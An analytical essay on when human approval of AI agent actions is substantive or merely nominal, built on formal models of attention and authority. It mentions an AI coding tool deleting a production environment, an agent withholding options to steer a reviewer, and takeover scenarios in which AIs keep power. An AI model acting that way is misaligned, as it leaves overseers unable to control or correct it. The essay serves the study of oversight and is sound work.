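# Nominal and Substantive Human Oversight of AI When Attention and Time Are Costly

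## The reviewer's decision and the quantities that describe it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat it as a deliberate activity that somebody has to assign and make time for, aimed at lowering the risk of using a system for a particular task. In one widespread form, a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. For example, a credit officer signs off a memo that a language model drafted, or a programmer allows a command to run. Such a person is usually called the "human in the loop", a term that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces partly to aviation, where the operator is there to prevent accidental harm, and partly to debates about autonomous weapons, where a human must authorise the consequential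 act.

A reviewer who can reject outputs may still approve nearly all of them without examining them, because examining takes time and attention and most outputs are fine. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, and a signature alone does not show that oversight was effective.

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, lets a language model edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the program in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's sample prompt for a shell command shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The developer can answer Yes, answer Yes and switch off further prompts for that command, hand the session over to automatic checking, or answer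 No. Because the program enforces the permissions and the model cannot override them, a refused command does not run. If the developer attaches a comment to the refusal, the model receives it as the reason and continues working. Without a comment, the model's turn normally ends.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar approval policy and must ask before it leaves its sandbox (the area where it may act freely) or uses the network. In Claude Code, however, manual approval is no longer the usual starting point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a second model would check commands by default in most subscribers' new sessions. One reason it gave was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The developer in this example has kept Manual mode on and answers every prompt in person.

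### Four outcomes and what they cost

Suppose the developer has asked for an account with read-only access to billing data, and a command that comes up for approval assigns a cloud role with full administrative control. (This happened inside Anthropic, where the automatic check stopped it.) The command is well formed but grants far more access than the developer requested, and somebody who looked only at the command might see nothing wrong. Similarly, an instruction to upload code is routine if the destination is the team's private repository but causes a leak if the destination is public.

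So "good" and "bad" have to refer to the output in its setting. An output is good if a reviewer who knew everything relevant about it would approve it, and bad if that reviewer would reject it. There are therefore four outcomes: the developer approves a good command, rejects a bad one, approves a bad one or rejects a good one. The last two are mistakes, and they are not equally serious.

The loss, L, is the harm from approving a bad output, which here means whatever follows from an account with far too much power. The delay cost, r, is the harm from rejecting a good output. The agent stops or looks for another way to do the task, and the developer loses some minutes. Both quantities are averages over cases that vary widely. Anthropic's scale for the severity of harm in coding sessions runs from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code, so a single L is a simplification,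 though a useful one.

The error rate ε is the share of bad outputs among those that reach the reviewer, so it can differ from the agent's own error rate. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking, and each "don't ask again" lets another family of commands run without a prompt. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands, 100 of them bad, and 8,000 harmless ones run without a prompt. The agent errs 1% of the time, but the developer sees 100 bad commands among 2,000 prompts, so ε is 5%.

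What the developer does with those prompts takes two more numbers:

- The catch rate, h, is the probability that the reviewer rejects a bad output.
- The false-rejection rate, f, is the probability that the reviewer rejects a good one.

These quantities determine the approval rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer approves, which equals 1 − εh − (1 − ε)f. Most organisations have this number at hand, since any log of verdicts contains it. It depends on both the quality of the machine's outputs and the reviewer's behaviour, so nobody can infer either from it without knowing something about the other.

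Two hypothetical developers face the same 2,000 prompts. One checks each command against the request. The other never looks at the command and answers No to one prompt in twenty for unrelated reasons, such as pressing the wrong key or wanting to stop for lunch. The figures are invented and chosen to give round numbers.

| | Reads the commands | Does not read them |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, rejected | 81 | 5 |
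| Bad, approved | 19 | 95 |
| Good, rejected | 19 | 95 |
| Good, approved | 1,881 | 1,805 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate h | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| False-rejection rate f | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Responsiveness h − f | 0.80 | 0 |

Both developers approve 1,900 commands and reject 100. If approving a bad command counts ten times as much as rejecting a good one (L = 10, r = 1), the weighted mistakes total 209 for the developer who reads and 1,045 for the one who does not. Approving all 2,000 would give a total of 1,000. In this example, rejecting at random is therefore slightly worse than rejecting nothing, because it stops five bad commands and 95 good ones.

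### Nominal and substantive review

The last row of the table gives responsiveness, h − f, which measures how much more likely the reviewer is to reject a bad output than a good one. Review is nominal when a person is required to approve the output but the verdict does not depend on whether it is good or bad, so responsiveness is zero. Review is substantive when the verdict does depend on the output's quality and a rejection takes effect. Responsiveness comes in degrees, and a reviewer at 0.1 is closer to the developer who never reads than to the one who always reads.

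The catch rate alone would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects every output, even though those verdicts carry no information about the outputs. This reviewer's false-rejection rate, f, is also one, so subtracting f from the catch rate removes the credit for indiscriminate rejection.

A separate condition is that a rejection takes effect. The permission prompt meets this condition because the program will not run what the developer refused. But if a manager in an office routinely reinstates whatever the reviewer turned down, the condition is not met, and the reviewer protects nobody by reading carefully.

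A single approval does not show whether either condition holds. When `npm test` comes up, both developers correctly press Yes, and the log records the same keystroke for each. They differ in what they would have answered if the administrative role had been on the screen. If no bad command comes up all afternoon, both may approve every command, and even complete records of the two sessions may be identical. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when a high share of a deployed system's outputs are approved unchanged, the cause may be either a strong model or a ceremonial review.

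"Ceremonial" is one of several words now used for human oversight that exists in form but not in substance. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a survey of the literature on accountability for applications of language models, distinguish ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning behind an output. They also criticise writers who invoke human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Kasneci and Kasneci use "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how scientists supervise AI agents, write that oversight "becomes nominal" when users get too little visibility or control, and that an approval prompt then gives the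 appearance of supervision without the conditions needed to act on it.

These definitions overlap but aren't equivalent. Chaturvedi and colleagues look at what the reviewer does, while Kasneci and Kasneci look at what the reviewer is able to do. Responsiveness is about results, and neither of the other two guarantees it. A developer may actively question a command for ten minutes and still be unable to tell a safe role from a dangerous one, in which case h still equals f. The opposite case is more troubling for anyone who hopes to fix review by equipping reviewers better, because the developer at the prompt may have the expertise, authority and time to review the command and still not look. That oversight is not fictional in Kasneci and Kasneci's sense, since the developer has the capacity to review, but it is nominal because the verdict ignores the output.

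### Approving each action and monitoring

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approving each action from monitoring a system by the person's causal role. The process produces nothing without an approver, whereas a monitor can interrupt or override a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a developer walks away, a command that needs permission therefore does not run, while an agent that only needs monitoring carries on. An inattentive approver still has to press Yes, which leaves a record that looks like consent, while an inattentive monitor leaves no record of a decision.

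Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people who monitor a system and can intervene without taking part in every decision. In their view, a system can have a human in the loop and still provide no oversight in the sense that matters for the law. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and compares the approver to a gate, which provides no oversight once people pass through it routinely. Most writers use the word more loosely and count approval as one kind of oversight, but even on that definition, approval provides no oversight once it becomes routine.

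Products tend to combine the two. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, its announcement, quoted by Passi and Singh, promised that the system would request permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it at any point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third role, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and liable to turn into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It also calls such approval impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. That seems too strong, because manual mode in Claude Code comes close to it, with read-only commands exempt, although a developer who faces hundreds of prompts a day might struggle to review them well.

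Decisions are easier to count under approval than under monitoring. Every output that reaches the reviewer gets a verdict, so h and f are shares of a definite set. When a monitor doesn't intervene, the action may have looked fine, or nobody may have been looking.

### Two explanations of an unexamined approval

Return to the developer and the administrative role, and suppose the answer is Yes. There are two quite different stories about how that happened.

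In one story, the developer never took in the name of the role. The previous two hundred prompts had been harmless, checking what a cloud role permits meant opening another page, and the developer had other work to do. In the theory of rational inattention, people choose how much to learn before they act, weighing better decisions against the cost of attention. The attention cost, κ, is the reviewer's cost per unit of information about the output, in the same units as L and r. The developer need not be lazy or mistaken about the odds to skip the reading. In the table above, reading all 2,000 commands lowered the cost of mistakes from 1,000 under blanket approval to 209, a saving of about 0.4 per command. If reading a command costs more than that, the developer does better to approve them all unread than to read them all. If the agent made only a fifth as many mistakes, with the same h and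 f, the saving would shrink to about 0.07 per command, and even a glance might not be worth it.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that meaningful oversight demands the same time, attention and expertise that adopting the system was supposed to free up. It concludes that, for general-purpose AI, promising both productivity and human judgement over the same work is incoherent. This goes too far as a universal claim, because checking often takes much less effort than producing. A developer can read `npm test` in a second, for example. The claim is much closer to true where checking means redoing the work. The prompts also lean somewhat towards commands that are slow to check. Claude Code always asks the developer about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which take the longest to read, because its own analysis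 cannot parse them.

In the other story, the developer did read the line. The role clearly granted full control when the request was for read-only access, but the developer assumed the agent must have had some reason for choosing it. The developer had the information but misjudged it, giving the agent's proposal more weight than the evidence allowed. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against available evidence that it is wrong.

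The two can operate in the same person at the same time, and much of what people report about oversight fits either. Passi and Singh observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. As an agent improved, a developer who economises on attention would check it less, and so would a developer who trusts it more than its record justifies. But the two developers would respond differently to a clearer prompt. Suppose it displayed, in large type, "this role can delete the whole account". A developer who had skipped that fact in the original prompt could now notice it with almost no effort, and would probably change the answer to No. A developer who had read it and deferred to the agent already knew about the risk, so the larger type would probably make no difference.

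## How formal models separate holding a decision from making it

The developer had the right to refuse, but the agent's choice took effect whether the developer skipped the name of the role or read it and deferred. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Their examples include shareholders with limited control over a board, and top executives who often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

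### Why an uninformed principal approves

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and proposes one. In the coding example, the developer is the principal. All the projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would want to pick blindly. The agent learns what every project is worth with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The principal can also investigate, learning everything with probability E at a cost g_P(E) that rises more and more steeply with E.

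If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth V to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she accepts, because if she overruled it she would have to choose without information. The agent's favourite is worth αV to her on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one.

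The principal's expected payoff is therefore

EV + (1 − E)αeV − g_P(E).

Becoming informed gets her V in place of the αeV she could expect anyway, so she investigates up to the point where that difference equals the marginal cost:

(1 − αe)V = g_P′(E).

The agent also pays to become informed, and gains v if its favourite goes through. Its condition is

(1 − E)v = g_A′(e).

The agent's knowledge only pays off when the principal has none, so the agent puts in more effort when she is less likely to overrule it. (Aghion and Tirole write B and b for V and v.)

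Suppose that V = 1 and that investigating costs E²/2. The marginal cost is then E, and the principal's condition becomes E = 1 − αe. If αe = 0.5, she informs herself half the time. If αe = 0.95, then E = 0.05, and 19 times out of 20 she has only the agent's proposal to guide her. Her net gain from being able to investigate falls by a factor of 100, from 0.125 to 0.00125, because she investigates a tenth as often and each investigation is worth a tenth as much. Higher stakes make her investigate more. With αe still at 0.95, raising V to 10 brings E back to 0.5.

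At a permission prompt, the proposal is on the screen before the developer decides whether to examine it. Aghion and Tirole also allow for this order. The principal then investigates only when there is a proposal, so e drops out of her condition, which becomes (1 − α)V = g_P′(E). In the version with two worthwhile projects, 1 − α is the chance that the agent has proposed the wrong one. This equals the error rate ε if "bad" means a proposal that an informed principal would overrule. An informed developer rejects every bad command and no good ones, and an uninformed developer approves everything, so h = E, f = 0 and responsiveness is E.

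With the same V and cost function, E = ε. The principal catches half the mistakes of an agent that is wrong half the time, but only 5% of the mistakes of an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The share of all outputs that are bad and still get approved falls from 25% to 4.75%, so a tenfold drop in the error rate cuts approved mistakes only about fivefold. These figures probably understate the reason to check, because the wrong project in this version is worth nothing to the principal, while an account with full administrative control could do real damage.

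In this model, E stays above zero as long as the agent is imperfect, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the first bit of attention takes almost no effort. (Models of rational inattention make a different assumption about this effort, and in them a reviewer may stop looking altogether.) An uninformed principal can also still benefit from her right to refuse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one option would harm her and the agent can supply proof that she can check without effort. She can then withhold approval until the agent has ruled that option out. The developer could do the same by refusing any new role until the agent displays the role's list of permissions, provided the list comes from the cloud provider and not from the agent's own summary.

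### Overload and urgency

If the principal supervises m identical agents and her cost depends on the total attention she spends, her condition becomes (1 − αe)V = g_P′(mE), which in the numerical example gives E = (1 − αe)/m. With αe = 0.5, a developer running one coding session checks half of what it proposes. With five sessions open, the developer spends the same total attention on five times as many proposals, and so checks a tenth of those in each session.

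Aghion and Tirole argue that this overload also has a benefit. A boss with too many subordinates can't interfere much, and because the subordinates know this, they put more work into their proposals. In their model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, meaning that one more employee would lose it money if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. They add that the boss would do better to commit to spending her time on something else, but her subordinates would not believe the commitment.

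This benefit probably doesn't carry over to a coding agent. A junior manager who expects to be overruled may stop preparing proposals, but a language model has no obvious reason to investigate less because the developer reads its commands. If the agent's effort e doesn't respond to the developer's effort E, an overloaded developer loses control without getting any extra initiative from the agent.

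The human's effort, however, may well depend on how much the machine decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models the human as the agent of an organisation that divides decisions between that person and an AI. The AI's choices suit the organisation better, but a person who seldom decides has less reason to learn anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes such people as those who "fall asleep at the wheel". Athey and colleagues find that when the organisation wants the person's effort, it becomes more likely to leave that person the decision and to invest less in making the AI reliable. This is a strange recommendation for anyone buying a safety system, but it follows from the same logic that reduced E from 0.5 to 0.05.

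For urgency, Aghion and Tirole let the principal start looking only once the proposal has arrived, and the only cost of looking is delay. The project stays worth something for a time T. Let λ be her chance per minute of discovering what the projects are worth when she starts to look, and ρ the rate at which she discounts the future. She approves without checking at all if

α/(1 − α) ≥ λ(1 − exp(−ρT))/ρ.

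If the principal waits a minute, she loses a minute of the agent's project, which is worth a fraction α of the best one, but gains a chance λ of switching to the best project for the remaining time. Discounting hardly matters over short periods, so the right-hand side is close to λT. If λ is 0.1, learning which project is best takes about ten minutes. A principal with α = 0.5 then approves without reading whenever the project has ten minutes or less to run. With α = 0.95, the limit rises to 190 minutes. Unlike the basic model, this one can produce a catch rate of exactly zero without assuming that the principal dislikes effort.

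### Who could change the outcome

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and do not model effort. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members all want the same thing, they get it regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

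Take a credit committee of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who decide by majority. Any two of them can settle a loan, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two members. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They also describe three ways in which human control can shrink:

- *Disenfranchisement* removes people from the decision. If Chloe leaves and the other two must agree, only one minimal coalition is left.
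- *AI enfranchisement* gives an AI a place in the deciding group. If an AI takes Chloe's seat, there are still three minimal coalitions of two, and only their membership reveals that two of the three now include a machine.
- *Agenda control* leaves the votes alone and changes which options reach the voters. The AI might draft the loan terms that the committee chooses between.

Their end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A firm whose sole owner decides everything already fits that description, so whether the end state is alarming depends on who the members are. If they are AIs, Boudreaux expects it to be hard to leave. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says that the AIs might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the AIs would be costly.

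At the permission prompt, the developer belongs to every coalition that can get a command run, and can also block it alone. A developer who has pressed Yes 2,000 times without looking has the same place in these coalitions as one who has studied every line, because coalitions are defined by what people could bring about, regardless of what they know. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications, but an organisation could meet any such minimum with reviewers who approve everything without reading it.

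In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests more behavioural warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. Aghion and Tirole also propose counting how often principals overrule their agents, but they note that an agent may never make a proposal it knows the principal would reject, so a principal with a great deal of real authority can have very little to overrule.

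### Hard cases

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, review is nominal when the reviewer has formal authority and the agent has real authority. The nearest equivalent in Moon and Boudreaux is a reviewer whose agreement no decisive coalition needs. Responsiveness, h − f, is a third test, and the three tests give different results for some ordinary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Responsiveness | Aghion and Tirole | Moon and Boudreaux |
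|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | Nominal | Nominal | Full human power |
| Reads closely, system almost perfect | Substantive | Substantive | Full human power |
| Sees errors, cannot stop them | Verdicts respond, outcomes don't | Nominal | Nominal |
| Judges only options the system selected | Depends on what counts as bad | Nominal, unless she finds the other options | Full voting power, but under agenda control |

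**An attentive reviewer of a nearly perfect system.** Suppose one command in a thousand is bad, and the developer reviewing them catches 90% of bad commands and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. Her approval rate is about 98.9%, which looks much like inattention, but her responsiveness is 0.89, and she passes all three tests. Her catch rate is, however, far higher than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts with V = 1 and the quadratic cost. Under those assumptions, an error rate of 0.1% justifies a catch rate of only 0.1%, and the stakes would have to be 900 times as high to justify 90%. So either the stakes are that high, or reading takes her very little effort, or she is working harder than her own interest would warrant.

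When a reviewer can see errors but cannot stop them, the review is neither nominal nor substantive, because the verdict depends on the output but a rejection has no effect. The measure is easy to fix by counting the outputs that are stopped instead of those that are rejected. Suppose the reviewer rejects bad outputs with probability h and good ones with probability f, and a rejection holds with probability s whatever the output. The probability of being stopped is then s(h − f) higher for bad outputs than for good ones. If h − f is 0.8 but a manager reinstates nine in ten rejected outputs, the corrected measure is 0.08.

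Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions capture this case, since the system can act without her approval. Aghion and Tirole's model distinguishes two versions of it. She may have no right to overrule, in which case the organisation has delegated the decision and her title is misleading, or she may have the right but find that undoing the action would cause a greater loss than it prevents. They analyse a principal who can reverse a project only after it has started, and who does so only when a great deal is at stake. If the loss from reversal exceeds even those stakes, she lets the project run despite being fully informed. More training or a clearer screen would not help this reviewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly lists a practical ability to refuse or stop an action among a reviewer's needs, alongside information, competence and time.

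**The reviewer sees only options the system selected.** The developer wants read-only access to billing data, and the agent offers three roles, all of which can also change the data. The developer reads carefully and picks the least powerful one. A narrower role exists, but the agent left it out.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent chooses which of the payoffs it has discovered to pass on. This gives it no power over an informed principal, who has learned about every project, including those the agent didn't mention. A reviewer who perfectly understands what is on the screen but knows nothing else isn't informed in that sense. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs. It concludes that such a system can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal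 sign-off. Moon and Boudreaux treat the same situation as agenda control, which Boudreaux calls the most subtle of three mechanisms because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded.

Voting power captures the agent's influence over which options reach the reviewer only if we count coalitions over all the options that exist, not just those the reviewer sees. If the developer can't discover the narrower role, for example, no coalition can bring it about without the agent.

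Responsiveness is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on which outputs count as bad. Suppose that, out of 200 outputs, 10 are visibly wrong and another 30 are acceptable but clearly worse than something the system withheld. The reviewer rejects 9 of the 10 and nothing else. If only the visible errors are bad, responsiveness is 0.9. But a reviewer who knew everything relevant would also reject any of the other 30 for which the better option was worth the delay. If that is true of all 30, there are 40 bad outputs and responsiveness is 9/40, or about 0.23. The stricter count is right in principle but much harder to carry out, because somebody has to find out what the system withheld.

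How much this matters in practice depends on how hard the missing options are to find. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reasonably treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. A developer who can ask for a list of all available roles can look beyond the options the agent offers. Military targeting leaves less room for that. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, warns that an AI that ranks options already narrows the decision space, even though the human keeps primary authority. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI asks its overseer to approve or veto a particular strike, it is far too late. That is too strong if it means that a veto is worthless, since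 a veto can still prevent the strike, though it can't recover alternatives that a person or system discarded earlier.

An agent also shapes the choice by how it divides up the work. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an incident at Amazon involving a coding tool that engineers had authorised. To fix a problem, the tool chose to delete and recreate a production environment, and a thirteen-hour outage followed. The article also warns that a record might show 47 approvals from a user and nothing about where they lead. Each command in such a series might look acceptable by itself, so a developer who sees one line at a time could read every word and still approve the command that completes the damage. A fully informed reviewer would reject that command because they would know the earlier ones and the plan behind them.

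## Rational inattention and the point at which approving unread is optimal

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the developer always checks at least a few commands. Rational inattention theory instead assumes that every bit of information, including the first, takes effort to acquire, so a reviewer who correctly weighs that effort against the benefit of checking stops looking altogether once errors are rare enough.

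The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention in the early 2000s, starting from the difference between information that is available and information that somebody has taken in. *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the example of a person who has the whole internet at hand and chooses to read very little of it. People choose what to look at and how closely, so to some extent they also choose which mistakes they will make.

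*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, treating skimming a proposed code change as a cost-benefit decision. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, also said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

### The price of information

Before looking, the developer knows only that a share ε of the commands are bad. Entropy measures how uncertain this leaves them about the next one:

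H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

Entropy is zero when the developer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when good and bad are equally likely. Looking at a command raises the developer's probability that it is bad if something seems odd, and lowers it if nothing does. On average, looking reduces entropy, and the average reduction is called mutual information, I. Sims's attention cost is κI, which economists often call the Shannon cost, after the founder of information theory.

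The cost depends only on how much the developer learns (I), not on whether they read the line, opened the documentation or asked a colleague. Coding theory justifies this because someone asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions needs, on average, a number of questions proportional to I.

The example in this section uses r = 1, L = 100 and κ = 25. If rejecting a good command wastes two minutes, then approving a bad one leads to 200 minutes of repairs. At ε = 0.3%, blanket approval loses εL = 0.30 per command on average, or 36 seconds, while finding out for certain whether each command is good would take κH(ε) = 0.51, or 61 seconds, so blanket approval is better than certainty. But the developer can also check less thoroughly, for example with a glance that catches most bad commands and misjudges some good ones.

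### The choice rule

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out the best policy for somebody who faces this cost and has a fixed set of actions to choose from. The policy is probabilistic, so the same command might get a Yes on one occasion and a No on another. Let p be the overall approval rate, which makes the odds of rejection across all commands (1 − p)/p. The rule multiplies these odds by e^(L/κ) if the command is bad and by e^(−r/κ) if it is good:

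h/(1 − h) = e^(L/κ) × (1 − p)/p

f/(1 − f) = e^(−r/κ) × (1 − p)/p

In the example, a bad command raises the odds of rejection by a factor of 55, while a good one lowers them by only 4%. The developer puts nearly all the effort into avoiding the more harmful mistake, approving a bad command.

The approval rate p must also equal the share of commands that the rule approves, so p = 1 − εh − (1 − ε)f. At ε = 0.3%, p is 94.2%. The developer then behaves as if every approval came with a bonus of κ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 70. This bonus reduces the perceived loss from approving a bad command from 100 to 30, and the developer catches 77% of bad commands. At ε = 0.1%, the bonus is 124, which is more than the loss, and the catch rate drops to 27%. Maćkowiak and colleagues call such a bonus a bias, but the developer has good reason to adopt it, because it reflects how rarely No is the right answer.

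### The always-approve threshold

To find out when the best approval rate is exactly 100%, compare an action that the reviewer never takes with the one they always take. For each state, calculate what the unused action would gain, divide by κ and take the exponential. If the average of these exponentials is at most 1, the reviewer does best to leave the action unused. (This follows from the optimality conditions that Maćkowiak and colleagues report.)

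For a developer who always approves, the unused action is rejection. It would lose r on a good command and gain L on a bad one, so approving everything is optimal when

(1 − ε)e^(−r/κ) + εe^(L/κ) ≤ 1.

Solving for ε gives the always-approve threshold:

ε* = (1 − e^(−r/κ)) / (e^(L/κ) − e^(−r/κ)).

If attention is extremely scarce, κ is much larger than either stake, and the condition reduces to εL ≤ (1 − ε)r. This only compares approving everything unread with rejecting everything unread, and it puts the threshold in the example at 0.99%. The threshold is lower when attention is less scarce, because a developer who can learn something about a command can stop a bad one without rejecting everything unread.

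With κ = 25, the threshold is 0.0392/53.64, or about 0.073%. The developer stops reading when fewer than about one command in 1,370 is bad.

| Error rate ε | Approval rate | Catch rate h | False-rejection rate f | Bad commands approved per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.3% | 94% | 23% | 56 |
| 0.3% | 94.2% | 77% | 5.6% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 27% | 0.7% | 73 |
| 0.07% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 70 |
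| 0.03% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Above an upper threshold of about 4% bad commands, the developer does best to reject every command unread. This is also nominal review, though few people would keep using such an agent for long.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the loss from a bad command, L, than to the delay cost, r. Doubling r roughly doubles the threshold, to 0.14%, while doubling L cuts it to 0.0013%, or about one in 76,000. So a developer who would read nothing in a test environment might read closely in a live one, even if the agent is equally reliable in both.

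### Why a better AI may not reduce approved errors

In the last column of the table, cutting the agent's error rate from 0.3% to 0.1% increases the number of bad commands that get through from 69 to 73 per 100,000, because the developer catches a much smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. Let a be the share of bad commands among those the developer approves, and b the share among those the developer rejects. Combining the choice rule with Bayes' rule gives

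b = e^(L/κ)a and 1 − b = e^(−r/κ)(1 − a).

Adding the two equations gives 1 = e^(L/κ)a + e^(−r/κ)(1 − a). This is the condition for the threshold, with a in place of ε, so a = ε*. The error rate ε has dropped out. As long as the developer reviews at all, 0.073% of approved commands are bad, whether the agent gets one command in a hundred wrong or one in a thousand. (Among rejected commands, the share is always 4%, so 24 out of 25 rejections hit a good command. With L a hundred times r, that is a reasonable price.)

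The improvement does benefit the developer. As ε falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, the number of good commands rejected drops from about 5,560 to 660 per 100,000, the developer spends less attention, and the total cost of mistakes and attention falls from 0.25 to 0.10 per command. But someone harmed only by approved errors, such as a customer whose data leaks, gains nothing from a better agent until ε falls below ε*. Below that point the developer reviews nothing, so each further reduction in ε reduces approved errors by the same amount. At ε = 0.03%, an unreviewed agent lets through 30 bad commands per 100,000, fewer than half as many as get through at ε = 0.3% with a developer who catches 77%.

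This result was milder in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a tenfold drop in the error rate cut approved mistakes about fivefold.

The incentive to review is also very small near the threshold. At ε = 0.3%, the best policy beats blanket approval by 0.049 per command, or about six seconds on the scale above. At ε = 0.1%, the advantage is 0.0011, or about an eighth of a second, so almost any extra nuisance would be enough to stop a developer from reading.

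A higher attention cost can therefore end review even if the agent doesn't change. If κ doubles to 50, perhaps because the commands are harder to interpret, ε* rises to 0.31%. The developer who faced an error rate of 0.3% and caught 77% of bad commands now catches none. Approved errors rise from 69 to 300 per 100,000, but the approval rate only rises from 94.2% to 100%, which a manager looking at a dashboard could easily miss. Halving κ to 12.5 lowers the threshold to about one in 39,000, so a display that makes commands easier to judge could improve review more than a better agent would.

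### Adding a second machine

A second program can also help the developer by examining each command first and reporting what it finds, as the automatic check in Claude Code does. Little of the literature on rational inattention deals with such arrangements. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, know of only a few studies besides their own that apply the framework to people working with AI.

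*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) has a main model in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the person tries to be right as often as possible. A case is good only if two separate facts about it are favourable. The machine reports one of these facts accurately, with no effort from the person. If that fact is unfavourable, the case is bad and the decision is settled. If it is favourable, the case is more likely to be good than before, and the person decides how much to investigate.

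When both stakes equal 1, the person decides without looking if the starting probability that a case is good is below 1/(e^(1/κ) + 1) or above e^(1/κ)/(e^(1/κ) + 1). Between these limits, the person investigates and is right with a probability equal to the upper limit, whatever the starting probability. A graph of accuracy against the starting probability is therefore flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. The machine's report splits one starting probability into two, one lower and one higher. Because of the graph's shape, the average accuracy at those two points is at least as high as at the original one, so the machine never makes the person less accurate overall.

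It can, however, make one type of mistake more common. Suppose an agent writes patches for a hard bug, only a quarter of them are good, and κ = 1. The lower limit is 27%, so the developer rejects every patch unread and is right 75% of the time. Now add a test suite that fails half the patches, all of them bad. The developer starts reading the patches that pass, because half of them are good, and accuracy rises to 87%. But the developer now also approves some bad patches (6.7% of all patches), so the catch rate falls from 100% to 91%. Review has nonetheless become substantive, because its responsiveness has risen from zero to 0.64.

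The tests also made the developer work harder. A developer with κ = 0.25 would have read the patches anyway, and the tests reduce the attention this takes by about a third. The abstract of *Human and Machine* likewise links extra effort to people under the greatest cognitive strain, for example from time pressure or multitasking. Such a person would otherwise decide without looking, but the machine's report leaves enough doubt to make looking worthwhile.

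Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to unequal stakes. Their threshold for deciding without looking is ε* in different notation. The pattern of results carries over, and also appears in the running example. If a filter stops two-thirds of the bad commands and no good ones before they reach the developer at ε = 0.3%, the error rate among the remaining commands is about 0.1%. The developer therefore reads less, and the number of bad commands that get through rises from 69 to about 72 per 100,000. The total loss from mistakes still falls, from about 12,400 to 7,900, because the developer rejects far fewer good commands. Whether this is an improvement depends on who bears each kind of loss.

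The results also cover a machine that makes mistakes. Such a machine still never lowers expected accuracy, but it can now increase either type of mistake, though not both at once.

### When advice lowers the quality of decisions

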